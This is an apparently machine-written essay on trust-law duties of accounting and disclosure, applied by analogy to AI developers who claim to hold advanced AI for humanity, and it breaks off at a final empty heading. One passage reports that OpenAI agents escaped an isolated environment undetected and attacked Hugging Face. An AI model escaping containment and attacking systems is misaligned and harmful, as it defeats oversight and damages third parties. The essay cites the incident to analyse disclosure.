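# What a Trustee of Advanced AI Must Disclose and What It May Keep Secret

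## Trusts, fiduciaries and the claim that AI is held for humanity

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person, the trustee, holds property for the good of another, the beneficiary. Because the trustee controls property in which the beneficiary has a stake, courts have long required trustees to keep accounts and to tell beneficiaries what they need to protect themselves, while allowing trustees to keep some things secret. These rules developed around family money and charities, but they are now relevant to some developers of advanced artificial intelligence, who say that they are building it on humanity's behalf. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has gone furthest by using the legal term "fiduciary". Such a developer also knows things that could do serious damage if it published them. A duty of openness borrowed from trust law would therefore need limits, and someone would have to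 decide what they are.

### An ordinary family trust

Suppose that Ruth wants her savings, and a house she lets out, to support her two grandchildren. She transfers both to her brother Daniel under a written deed, which requires him to spend the income on the children's upkeep and schooling and to divide the property between them when the younger turns twenty-five. Ruth is the settlor, the person who creates the trust. Daniel is the trustee, so the house and the bank account are in his name, and he can sign a lease or sell an investment as any owner could. The grandchildren are the beneficiaries. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025), describes the standard trust in the same terms and adds that its beneficiaries are "ascertainable", meaning that a court can work out who they are.

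Daniel's main legal duty is loyalty. He must use his powers for the children's interests, not his own. He may not lend the savings to his own business. He may not buy the house for himself, even at a price he thinks fair, unless the deed, a court or beneficiaries old enough to consent allow it. Good intentions do not excuse him, because the rule forbids him to put himself in a position where his interests conflict with theirs, even if he never acts on the conflict. If he breaks the rule, the children can sue without anyone's permission, through an adult while they are young, and ask the court to replace him or order him to repay.

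A trustee is one kind of fiduciary, the general name for anyone whom the law binds to act loyally for another. Company directors, lawyers and business partners are fiduciaries too, though the strictness of the duty varies. The most famous American statement of the duty comes from *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928). *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026), an essay about OpenAI, retells the case. Meinhard and Salmon had joined forces to lease and develop a New York property. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable one, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon should have disclosed the offer and let Meinhard share in it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo described the standard as the "punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". Salmon had not stolen from the venture, but his silence about the offer was part of the breach.

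### What the developers have promised

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and undertook to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. A year earlier Sam Altman, now the chief executive, had put the idea more plainly in an interview that Latsonas quotes: "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole." When it published the Charter, OpenAI was releasing most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Publishing less is compatible with the duty, since a loyal trustee may sometimes withhold information for the beneficiaries' sake. But OpenAI did not specify who would decide what to withhold or who would check the decision.

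OpenAI's website still carried both sentences from the Charter unchanged on 24 June 2026, but the Charter's legal force has shrunk. Until October 2025, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm placed the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit, according to long excerpts quoted by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the company's restructuring. OpenAI then moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and kept the original nonprofit above it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated conditions before agreeing not to object. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company would publish the Charter as the principles by which it carries out its mission.

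That is a real concession, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called it a key one, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). In its Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work). But the coalition argued that this promise would legally bind the new company only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which it had not done. The same reasoning seems to apply to the sentence about humanity.

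In April, Altman (2026) listed five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He mentioned neither the Charter nor any fiduciary duty. In a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named five core principles, not the Charter, as the guide to its work. But Altman did not say that his five principles replace the Charter, and he promised openness about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. The Charter is therefore best read as a current public commitment, though its influence on daily decisions is uncertain.

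Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured, leaving the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The conditions the attorneys general won partly make up for this. Under the memorandum, the new company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters.

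Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses similar language, giving its corporate purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI still speaks this way too. Its November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, says the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. OpenAI also published its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, "despite its competitive sensitivity". This disclosure was useful to readers, but OpenAI chose to make it, whereas a beneficiary's right to information does not depend on the trustee's willingness to share it.

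### Who can enforce what

AI developers use three legal forms that bear on the claim that AI is held for humanity. In each, the directors or trustees owe duties to somebody, but an ordinary member of the public would struggle to establish standing, the right to bring a claim to court.

The nonprofit comes closest to the Charter's language. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to the charity's purposes. Under the memorandum with California, the nonprofit's board owes fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and also its "public beneficiaries", in accordance with Delaware law. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity", but it also names the Attorney General as their representative. As the *Amoral Drift* chapter explains,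 normally only the directors and the attorney general can sue to enforce a nonprofit board's duties, and in Delaware even donors cannot. The only parties to the memorandum are OpenAI and the California Attorney General. The public gets a report on progress towards the mission at least once a year, while the Attorney General's office gets meetings with members of the nonprofit board twice a year and with senior company staff every quarter, along with "timely information" about operations.

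The public's position is weaker in a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate. Someone injured by an AI system may well be among the people materially affected, but still cannot sue over the balance the directors struck. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of them can bring such a suit, and judges defer heavily to directors who decided with care and without a conflict of interest. Latsonas adds that the Delaware courts have yet to define what balancing requires, though he thinks the Attorney General could in principle step in. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas he worried that the form leaves managers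 great leeway, including in how they report on whether they are meeting their public purpose.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that has also set up a trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company and its lawyers describe it as a purpose trust, a form that most American states now permit and that has a declared purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The trustees hold a special class of shares, not the AI models, and these shares carry the right to elect three of Anthropic's five directors once the company passes certain funding or time thresholds. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, the settlor has to appoint someone else to do so. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the trust agreement gives that power to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The *Amoral Drift* chapter rightly calls this arrangement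 curious, because shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company but have little reason to sue trustees who let through something unsafe and profitable. The trust agreement was not public when the chapter appeared in 2025, so outsiders could not check its terms.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's leaders ended without a ruling on whether they had betrayed a trust. Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust, meaning a trust for a public purpose, by abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it. They denied it. Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the unwinding of the restructuring, remedies similar to those a wronged beneficiary would seek. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland, California, found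 that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims as untimely, as Fortune (2026) reported. The limit for the charitable-trust claim was three years. Michigan Public (2026) said the jury had sidestepped the questions at the heart of the case, and Musk announced an appeal, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict therefore does not show whether OpenAI kept faith with its charitable purpose. Even a win for Musk, as a wealthy founder, would not have shown that a member of the public can sue.

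### Trustee in law, in likeness and in conscience

Here, "AI steward" means a developer, foundation or government that controls advanced AI and claims, or is said, to hold it for the public's benefit. People who call a steward a trustee may mean that it is legally a trustee, that it resembles one, or that it morally ought to act like one, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The claim that AI is held for humanity is currently mostly false as a matter of law. No court has ruled that an AI developer is a trustee for humanity. Some narrower claims are true. OpenAI's nonprofit directors owe loyalty to a charitable mission, the nonprofit holds charitable assets under California's supervision, and Anthropic's trustees are trustees of shares. None of these arrangements lets someone with no connection to them sue to see the records.

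Like Daniel, an AI steward has wide discretion over something that affects other people, knows far more about it than they do, and says that it acts for them. But there are also large differences. Ruth owned the house before she gave it to Daniel, whereas OpenAI built its technology itself, at first as a nonprofit and later with investors' money. By Latsonas's figures, Microsoft now holds roughly 27% of the business, and employees and other investors hold another 47%. A court can also identify two grandchildren and ask what is good for them, but people disagree widely about what is good for humanity.

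Loyalty is another difference. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigning website hostile to the restructuring, nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sat on the for-profit company's board a year after the agreement. Not For Private Gain had warned that the nonprofit's control would mean little if those directors became loyal mainly to the company. The coalition also noted that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, which gives it a reason to favour speed. Daniel could not take a comparable position without permission. The attorneys general allowed the overlap but required annual training for directors who serve on both boards and a safety committee that can halt a release, whose chair may not sit on the company's board. This falls some way short of Cardozo's standard. The comparison with a trustee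 is stronger for disclosure than for property or conflicts, because the public depends on the steward's account of itself at least as much as the grandchildren depend on Daniel's.

The moral claim can rest on a public promise, or on holding power over people who did not agree to it, even if no court would enforce the claim and the company is not exactly like a trustee. Latsonas doubts that a duty as broad as one to humanity can constrain anybody. This doubt is reasonable when the duty is supposed to settle which product to build or whom to sell it to, because directors can find some part of humanity that gains from almost any choice. It is weaker against narrower obligations, such as not misleading people about a danger to them. Much loose argument in this area confuses moral claims with legal ones. A reader who finds "fiduciary duty" in the Charter may wrongly conclude that the public has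 a legal right to OpenAI's files. But proving that no such right exists does not show that the company is morally justified in withholding them.

On any of these readings, the public cannot judge an AI steward it knows nothing about, just as Ruth's grandchildren cannot hold Daniel to his duty unless they can find out what he did with the rent. Yet some of what the public would need to know is dangerous to publish. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated computing environment undetected and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California's Attorney General is investigating. To decide whether OpenAI had been careful, an outsider would want to know how the agents got out and which weaknesses they exploited. If other systems still had those weaknesses, a full description would also help anyone who wanted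 to repeat the attack. People who have not seen the description cannot easily tell whether a steward is withholding it to protect the public or to protect itself.

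## Keeping accounts and answering for them

Daniel can show the grandchildren what he did with the rent only if he kept a record of it. Keeping that record is the first part of his duty to account. He must also produce it when the beneficiaries ask, and put right whatever it shows he did wrong, usually by paying money into the trust. Lawyers use the word "account" for all of this, which obscures the fact that a trustee can meet one part of the duty and fail another. A trustee who records every theft has kept good records but still owes the money. If he invests honestly but throws away the paperwork, he may owe nothing, though he will struggle to prove it.

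*I Want Information!* (Dal Pont, 2013) traces the duty to account to the beneficiaries' need to monitor the trustee, who legally owns the trust property. In *Mitchell and another v Sheikh Mohamed Bin Issa Al Jaber* (2025), the UK Supreme Court described a fiduciary as the steward of another person's property or affairs, who has to explain what has happened to them. The court added that the other person can ask for a formal account without showing any breach of duty. This makes sense because that person may need the accounts to find out whether there was a breach.

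33 Bedford Row's *Trustee's duty to account* collects decisions holding that an account need not take any particular form and that what counts as adequate depends on the circumstances. In *Royal National Lifeboat Institution and Others v Headley and Another* (2016), the judge said that every beneficiary may see the trust accounts, including one whose turn to benefit has not yet come. He also made a trustee who had failed to account for years pay his own legal costs instead of taking them from the estate. Courts may refuse to order an account, but the judge in *Henchley and Others v Thompson* (2017) said that they will not do so lightly. He ordered an account of one family trust and declined to order one for another, which by then consisted only of a property.

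### How a court takes an account

To "take" an account is to go through the trustee's record item by item and work out what he should be holding. It starts with an inventory of what the trust had on a given date. Law Journals' *Henchley & ors v Thompson & anr* (2024) describes Mr Thompson's updated account, which built on a valuation of £52,329 and then set out rent, dividends, expenses, tax, distributions and loans. The opening figure plus the receipts, minus the payments, should equal what the trustee has now.

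The beneficiaries can then object to particular entries. If they show that the trustee had no authority to make a payment, the court strikes it out. Lawyers call this falsifying the account, even if nobody forged anything. If the beneficiaries show that the trustee failed to collect something he would have received with reasonable care, the court adds it to the account, which is called a surcharge.

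Suppose Ruth's trust begins with 1,000,000 in cash, and a former tenant owes it another 50,000. Daniel gives 200,000 to a friend's business, which the deed does not allow. He never tries to collect the tenant's debt, and the tenant later goes bankrupt.

| Entry | Daniel's account | Account after objections |
|---|---|---|
| Opening cash | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Payment to the friend's business | −200,000 | 0 (falsified) |
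| Debt from the tenant | 0 | +50,000 (surcharged) |
| Balance | 800,000 | 1,050,000 |

Daniel should be holding 1,050,000 but has 800,000, so he owes the trust 250,000. His arithmetic was correct. The children dispute what he had authority to do and object to what he neglected to do, and they could not have raised either objection without seeing the entries.

If Daniel had used the 200,000 to buy shares in the business, and the shares had since doubled in value, the children could also choose to let the payment stand and keep the shares. The debt is harder for them to claim, because an ordinary account covers only what the trustee actually received. To claim the missing 50,000, they need an account "on the footing of wilful default", which requires only carelessness despite its name. Lord Justice Millett explained in the Court of Appeal's *Armitage v Nurse* (1997) that the trustee is then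 answerable for money he could have received with reasonable diligence.

English courts have complicated the simple sum by asking how much loss the breach caused. In *AIB v Redler* (2014), solicitors paid out a bank's loan money without clearing an earlier mortgage on the borrower's house, and the housing market then fell. The Supreme Court held them liable for about £300,000, the amount needed to clear the mortgage, because the bank would have lost the rest anyway. Penner (2016) complains that the judges left it unclear whether beneficiaries have lost the right to falsify in every case or only in some. The uncertainty matters less for a family trust like Ruth's. In a passage quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *Stevens v Hotel Portfolio II UK Ltd (In Liquidation) and another* (2025), Lord Toulson said that when a trustee of a traditional trust disposes of property without authority, the obvious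 remedy is to make him restore the assets or their value.

### When the records are missing

Daniel might reply that the tenant was broke all along, so chasing him would have achieved nothing. This is a good defence, but he has to prove it. The courts settled the point in *Re Brogden* (1888), where a trustee who had failed to pursue a legacy argued that pursuing it would have done no good.

*Carruthers v Carruthers* (1896) is closer to a case of missing records. The trustees of an estate let one trustee collect its rents and never made him deliver the regular accounts that the trust deed required. He ran off with the money. The other trustees argued that accounts would not have stopped him. Lord Herschell replied that they had to show this and could not ask the court to speculate in their favour.

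The rule exists mainly because the trustee usually knows what happened and the beneficiary does not. The trustee also controls whether the evidence exists, so he would have a reason to leave gaps in the record if they helped him. The UK Supreme Court relied on this imbalance in *Mitchell*. A company director had dishonestly transferred shares worth about €67 million away from a company in liquidation, and a later deal within his business group made them worthless. He argued that the company had therefore lost nothing. The court held that he had to prove that he had played no significant part in the later deal and had not gained from it at the company's expense, which he had not tried to do.

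The High Court's *Andrew Frank Pitman Hubbard & Anor v Robert William Pitman Hubbard* (2025) shows how this works in an ordinary dispute. Robert Hubbard and his then wife were trustees of land in Essex in which his twin brother Andrew and Andrew's wife had shares. None of them seems to have remembered that the trust existed until after Andrew sued. The trustees' accountants eventually produced an account showing just over £9 million of income and £5.87 million of spending, but they had not verified the figures and gave no opinion on them. Andrew and his wife filed 63 objections, mostly to the spending. In reply, the trustees relied on what the judge called "a remarkably small pool of documents". He had not ordered them to search for more, but he pointed out that a diligent search was strongly in their own interests because they had to prove what they had spent.

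Even a receipt may not be enough. The court in *Vanida Walker v Ekkachai Somboonsarn* quoted the Hubbard judgment's further question of whether the trustee spent the money for the trust or for his own benefit. A roofer's invoice proves that Daniel paid a roofer, but not whose roof it was. A trustee who cannot explain a payment may have to bear the cost himself, but this does not mean that a court presumes theft whenever paperwork is missing.

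### What a trust deed cannot remove

People who write trust deeds often try to protect trustees from liability. Paula Armitage was seventeen when a court approved a settlement of farmland for her benefit. She later alleged that the trustees had let a company run by her mother and grandmother farm the land, and had failed to supervise it. The deed excused the trustees from liability for any loss not caused by their own "actual fraud". In *Armitage v Nurse*, the Court of Appeal upheld that clause and held that it covered even gross negligence.

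But Millett also accepted that there is an "irreducible core of obligations" which no deed can take away. "If the beneficiaries have no rights enforceable against the trustees there are no trusts," he wrote. He identified the minimum as a duty to act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries, and rejected the argument that care and prudence belong to the core. Paula's lawyers had also listed the duty to account as a core duty, but he did not rule on it separately.

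Townsend (2026), in *When must trustees provide trust-related documents to beneficiaries?*, fills this gap by reading the case as recognising a duty to account. Tey (2012), in *Trustee's Duty of Disclosure*, is more careful, and objects that putting accountability in the core does not settle what trustees must account for. Some accountability does seem to follow from Millett's own reasoning, because a right to honest treatment is of little use to a beneficiary who can never check whether the trustee is honest. A trustee who kept no records so that nobody could check him would also find it hard to claim good faith. A deed can therefore excuse a trustee from paying for losses caused by his carelessness, but it can't plausibly remove his duty to account altogether.

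The same thought applies to AI stewards, though only by analogy. In a judgment of 1804 that Dal Pont quotes, Sir William Grant said that "an uncontrollable power of disposition" would be "ownership and not trust". A developer may own its models in this sense. If so, it would be odd for the developer to say that it holds them for humanity, because it would be claiming the role of trustee without accepting any of the duties that make someone a trustee.

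### Cobell and the government's missing accounts

In the best-known American failure to account, the trustee was the federal government. Under an 1887 statute, the United States divided much tribal land into individual plots and kept the legal title in trust for the Native American owners. The Department of the Interior leased out plots for grazing, logging and oil drilling, and was supposed to pay the income to the owners through individual accounts. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued on behalf of some 300,000 account holders to make the government account for the money, as Congress had instructed it to do in 1994.

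In *Cobell v. Babbitt* (1999), Judge Royce Lamberth found that the government did not know how much money was in the trust or how much should have been. Officials had lost or destroyed leases and ledgers over many decades. Treasury staff destroyed another 162 boxes of possibly relevant papers during the lawsuit, and Lamberth held the secretaries of the Interior and the Treasury in contempt for failing to produce documents. He ordered the government to write procedures for finding the missing information and preserving what was left, and to report to him every quarter. In *Cobell v. Norton* (2001), an appeals court largely upheld him and agreed that the government had a duty to account before Congress instructed it to.

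The appeals court set aside Lamberth's more detailed orders and in 2006 had the case moved to another judge, James Robertson. He concluded in 2008 that a full historical accounting was impossible with the money Congress was likely to provide, and instead awarded the account holders $455.6 million of the about $47 billion they had asked for. In 2009 the appeals court threw out that award, holding that the government should produce the best accounting it could afford. The parties settled that December for $3.4 billion. Of this, $1.4 billion was for the account holders, and most of the rest was for buying back plots that inheritance had split among many owners.

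The part of the settlement that dealt with the missing accounts paid each person a flat $1,000. This ended the dispute without an account, so nobody will ever know how close the payment came to what any one family was owed. The rule that missing records count against the trustee had limited effect here, partly because the trustee's budget depended on Congress and the judges were reluctant to run a government department. A government that held advanced AI for the public would have the same advantages.

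### An AI steward's account

No trust-law duty obliges an AI developer to draw up accounts of its models. If a steward did so on the pattern of a trust, the account would list at least the following:

- Each model it holds, including unreleased ones, with what tests have shown the model can do, how the testers measured this, and which tests nobody has run.
- Who has access, from the employees who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside customers and governments, and on what terms.
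- What the steward uses its models for internally, and what the models have permission to do without a person's approval.
- Incidents, with the date each began, the date somebody noticed, the people affected and what the steward changed afterwards.
- Decisions to release or withhold a model or a piece of information, with the names of those who decided and the evidence they had.

The list of models and capabilities serves as the opening inventory, and the entries for access, use and release resemble payments out of the fund. Releasing a model in breach of the steward's own safety rules would be like Daniel's gift to his friend, and failing to run a test it should have run would be like leaving the debt uncollected. A court that surcharges a trustee treats him as having received what he should have collected. A regulator could similarly treat a model that hasn't been tested for a dangerous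 capability as having it until the steward shows that it does not.

The last item requires more than trust law usually gives beneficiaries, since trustees generally need not explain how they exercised a discretion. But a steward's duty to keep records is separate from its duty to disclose them. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, an investigator would have needed a record of which models were running, what permissions they had, and who had approved the exercise. People's memories are less reliable than such a record, especially when those people may be blamed.

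Unlike a trust account, an AI steward's account cannot end in a sum of money. This difference affects only the duty to make good a loss, not the duties to keep records and produce them. Daniel can pay 250,000, but a developer whose model helped someone cause a disaster could not restore the world to its earlier condition by paying money, and there is no fund to pay into.

A trustee can also make good in ways other than paying money. Ho (2016) argues in *An Account of Accounts* that accounting is meant to put the beneficiaries or the fund back where they would have been had the trustee kept to his duty. Under the Hong Kong judgment in *Libertarian Investments Ltd v Hall* (2013), a court will order the trustee to restore the property itself if possible, and otherwise to pay money. *Stevens* also allows a trustee who has made an improper profit to account for it by handing over the property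 that represents it. An AI steward could likewise withdraw access it should not have granted, run a test it skipped, or repair a weakness and warn the people exposed to it. But a steward that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. The account would then serve only to show who made the decision and whether they should be allowed to make later ones.

A more serious difficulty is that financial accounts have a common unit, money, and AI accounts do not. Daniel's books have to balance, so a stranger can notice that 200,000 is missing, but nobody can notice a missing model by adding up a list of models. A checker could find some omissions by comparing the account with records that the steward keeps for other reasons, such as computing bills, access logs and customer contracts. A month of heavy computing that no listed model explains would suggest that something had been left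 out. The comparison would still miss an incident that used little computing, or a decision made in conversation. AI accounts would therefore need outside checking more than financial accounts do.

Such an account would also be worth stealing, because a description of a model's dangerous abilities, like a full description of the Hugging Face attack, could help an attacker. This is a strong reason to restrict who may read it, and possibly to store the most sensitive details separately. It is a weaker reason not to write the account at all. The steward already holds the model, which is usually more dangerous than a description of it, and the steward's staff need the description to fix the problem.

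There is an exception for detail that would exist only if someone created it for the file. If testers discover that a model can supply a missing step in making a weapon, they should not work out the rest of the recipe to complete the entry. They can record what they found, when, and what the steward decided to do about it. Danger can justify limiting who sees a record, but it is a poor reason for not making one. A steward that keeps a record can decide later whether a regulator, a court or the public should see it. If it keeps none, it has already ruled out showing it to any of them, and it may be unable to reverse that decision, as the Interior Department found when it searched for its ledgers.

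## The right to see trust documents and its limits

Suppose Daniel has kept a complete file: the trust deed, the accounts, the tenants' leases, a solicitor's advice, a private letter in which Ruth described her hopes for each grandchild, and his own notes on why he paid for one child's tutor and not the other's. Maya, the elder grandchild and now an adult, asks to read it. A century ago, an English judge would probably have asked whether she owned the papers, but a judge today would ask what the proper running of the trust requires. The answer may depend on how close her connection to the trust is, which papers she wants and what she is likely to do with them.

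### Documents as the beneficiary's property

The older view comes from *O'Rourke v Darbishire*, a 1920 decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Lord Wrenbury said that a beneficiary may see all the trust documents because "they are in this sense his own". He contrasted this with discovery, by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other side's papers. A beneficiary did not need a lawsuit or a reason. The right even extended to legal advice that the trustees had taken on the beneficiaries' behalf.

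Dal Pont notes that the dispute was about the confidentiality of legal advice, and that only one other judge said anything similar about ownership. Lawyers still relied on the passage for decades. It gave beneficiaries a firm claim that did not depend on the trustee's goodwill or on a judge's opinion of their motives. But the claim was never absolute. In *Erceg v Erceg* (2017), the Supreme Court of New Zealand referred to *Re Cowin* (1886), in which a judge had already said that a court could refuse documents even to someone with a property interest if disclosure would harm the beneficiaries as a group.

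The ownership theory also suits some trusts better than others. Ruth's deed eventually gives each grandchild half of the property, so we can naturally think of the fund as theirs. Suppose she had instead set up a discretionary trust, letting Daniel decide which of her descendants, or which charities, should get anything. None of these possible beneficiaries would own any part of the fund until Daniel chose them, so on a strict ownership theory none of them could look at his books. In *Chaine-Nickson v Bank of Ireland* (1976), an Irish judge recognized that if no possible beneficiary of such a trust could see its documents, nobody could call the trustees to account.

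### Privacy for the trustees' reasons

A different problem arises when a document shows why the trustees preferred one relative to another. In *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1965), trustees decided to give the remaining capital of a family fund to other people instead of a woman who would have received it by default. She asked for the accounts, the agendas and minutes of their meetings, and their letters. According to the High Court's judgment in *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (2008), the trustees gave her the accounts and copies of their earlier decisions to pay out capital, but refused the rest because they thought disclosure would hurt the family. A judge ordered them to hand over the rest, but the Court of Appeal overruled him.

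The appeal judges relied on a rule dating from 1851 that trustees need not explain how they exercise a discretion. That rule would be of little use if a beneficiary could find the explanation in the minutes, so the judges held that it prevailed even if the minutes were trust documents. Their order let the trustees withhold agendas, minutes, letters among themselves or with beneficiaries, and anything else that disclosed their reasons or the material on which they might have based them.

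Beneficiaries could no longer read how the trustees had compared them with one another, even if they were supposed to own the trust documents. But they gained some privacy. For example, Maya's brother could write to Daniel about his debts without worrying that she would find the letter in the file.

### Schmidt and the court's supervision

*Schmidt v Rosewood Trust* (2003) dealt with people who have no fixed share of a trust. The case went to the Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from the Isle of Man and some other places. Vitali Schmidt, a senior executive of the Russian oil company Lukoil, died in 1997 without a will. More than $105 million had gone into two Isle of Man trusts he had helped to set up. His son Vadim received about $14.6 million as administrator of the estate and believed this was only a fraction of what his father was due. The trustee company had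 produced some papers under an earlier court order, but with parts blanked out, and Vadim said they left him with more questions than before.

Schmidt won an order for fuller disclosure, but the Isle of Man's appeal court set it aside, according to Maitland Chambers' *Vadim Schmidt v Rosewood Trust Ltd (2003)*. The argument against him was that trust documents belong to people who own an interest in the fund, and that someone the trustees may or may not choose to benefit owns no such interest.

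Lord Walker, who gave the Privy Council's judgment, rejected ownership as the test, holding that a property right was "neither sufficient nor necessary". A beneficiary who asks a court for documents is asking it to use its supervisory jurisdiction, which is its power to oversee a trust and intervene if necessary. Vadim could therefore apply even if he had no property right. The Privy Council sent the case back to the first court to apply the new principles. Nolan (2016), in *The execution of a trust shall be under the control of the court*, calls this supervisory power ancient and well attested but largely unexamined, and says that it covers any trust.

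Under *Schmidt*, a court may have to decide:

- whether to give any relief at all to someone whose interest is discretionary, remote or easily removed;
- which classes of documents the trustee should disclose, and whether in full or in redacted form, with parts removed;
- what safeguards should limit the use of the documents, such as a promise to the court or inspection by professionals only.

Suppose Maya and a donkey sanctuary both ask for the accounts and minutes of the discretionary version of Ruth's trust. The sanctuary's only connection with the trust is that Daniel may give money to any charity he likes, so a court would probably refuse its request. Maya would probably get the accounts, perhaps with details of her brother's medical bills removed. If Daniel were still negotiating to sell the house, the court could let her accountant study the valuations on condition of not passing them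 on.

In *Schmidt*, Lord Walker said that no beneficiary, even one with a fixed share, has a right to every paper that could plausibly count as a trust document. Dal Pont objects that replacing a right with a judge's discretion makes results harder to predict and so encourages people to sue. Australian judges disagreed about whether to follow *Schmidt*. The judge in *Avanes v Marshall* (2007) accepted that beneficiaries no longer had a right to inspect trust documents, but said that trustees must still keep accounts and let beneficiaries see them. About six months later, another judge, in *McDonald v Ellis*, refused to apply *Schmidt* to a beneficiary with a fixed interest and called it a "drastic solution".

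Dal Pont's complaint has some merit. After *Schmidt*, Maya could no longer tell Daniel that the accounts were hers and had to guess what a judge would think. But the ownership test was uncertain too, since people could argue about what counted as a trust document. Dal Pont himself says that three of the cases that adopted *Schmidt* would have had the same result under the older approach. He also suggests a simpler basis for access, that every beneficiary, discretionary or not, is entitled to have the trust properly run. That would have solved Vadim's problem without making everyone else's access depend on a judge's discretion.

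### Facts, reasons and a father's letter

On any of these theories, Maya can expect to see how much rent Daniel collected, but probably not his notes about the tutor. Justice Sheller explained the difference in *Hartigan Nominees v Rydge*, a 1992 case from New South Wales that the High Court quoted in *Breakspear*. Trustees must disclose the deed, the accounts and the legal advice they took about their duties. These documents may determine what the trustees do, but they don't reveal the trustees' motives or reasoning. Minutes and agenda papers may reveal both, so trustees can keep them private.

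The amount Daniel paid the tutor is a fact, and his opinion that the younger child needed more help is a reason. A school report that he read before deciding is harder to classify. Sheller would generally have released it unless it revealed the trustee's reasoning. Justice Briggs, who decided *Breakspear*, protected more. He treated a family trustee's choice between beneficiaries as confidential "from start to finish", including the inquiries made beforehand. He gave the example of trustees who ask about a beneficiary's life-threatening illness when the beneficiary is better off not knowing about it. In England, then, beneficiaries can usually see facts about how a trustee managed the property, but they may not be able to see facts he collected in order to choose between them.

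*Breakspear* was a dispute over a wish letter, a non-binding letter in which the person behind a trust tells the trustees what he would like them to consider. Basil Dunning arranged for farmland, cottages and other property to go into trust in 1995 and died in 2002. The children from his first marriage learned of the trust in January 2005. The trustees gave them the deed that October but refused to show them their father's letter, saying that disclosure would cause discord in the family. Three of the four children sued.

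Briggs held that a wish letter is normally confidential, because it exists only to help trustees make a confidential decision. He argued that secrecy serves the beneficiaries as well as the trustees, because it lets trustees make discreet inquiries, leaves less to sue about, and makes it easier to find people willing to do a demanding and often unpaid job. In *Re Rabaiotti's Settlement* (2000), a Jersey court had already said that trustees may need to discuss the weaknesses in a beneficiary's character, and would be less frank if he could read what they said. Lord Truro argued for silence in 1851 on the ground that if trustees explain their decisions whenever the explanation is harmless, people will draw conclusions when they don't.

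Other lawyers replied that nobody can check a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Kirby, the dissenting judge in *Hartigan*, thought that the old cases reflected an outdated paternalism and that beneficiaries deserved reasonable assurance of the trustees' integrity. He accepted that disclosing a wish letter might cause hurt and embarrassment, but said that refusing to disclose it causes suspicion. The textbook *Underhill and Hayton* pointed out that beneficiaries cannot show that trustees ignored the purposes of the trust if they cannot find out what those purposes were.

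Briggs answered that beneficiaries may challenge the honesty and fairness of a discretionary decision, but not whether it was correct. He admitted that unworthy trustees might use confidentiality to hide their failings, but thought the risk manageable because a court can override confidentiality. This is only partly convincing. As Briggs himself described it, a court will not usually intervene over a bare refusal to disclose a wish letter unless the beneficiary has some evidence of bad faith or unfairness, and the best evidence may be in the papers she can't see. Any reasons a trustee gives can be examined, so a dishonest trustee has an incentive to give none. Confidentiality is therefore much safer when the beneficiaries already have good accounts. Maya can see from the accounts that Daniel paid 30,000 to his own daughter's company, even if she never reads his explanation.

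Briggs also checked the trustees' decision by reading the letter himself. They had given him a copy in a sealed envelope, along with a statement of what Basil had told them orally. He concluded that their refusal to disclose it was reasonable, and normally he would have upheld it. But the trustees planned to ask a court to approve their final division of the fund, and the children would then need the letter in order to respond. Waiting until then would only add cost and delay, so he proposed to order disclosure beforehand, but to give the trustees a chance to reconsider their plan first.

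He also doubted that the person who sets up a trust can forbid the trustees to disclose such a letter, because trustees must use information for the beneficiaries' good. Dal Pont disagrees, arguing that a trustee who has promised to keep a letter secret should not be free to break the promise whenever he thinks it best. This objection seems right when a trustee decides on his own to disclose the letter. It is weaker against a court order, since someone who creates a trust accepts that a court will supervise it.

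### Erceg v Erceg

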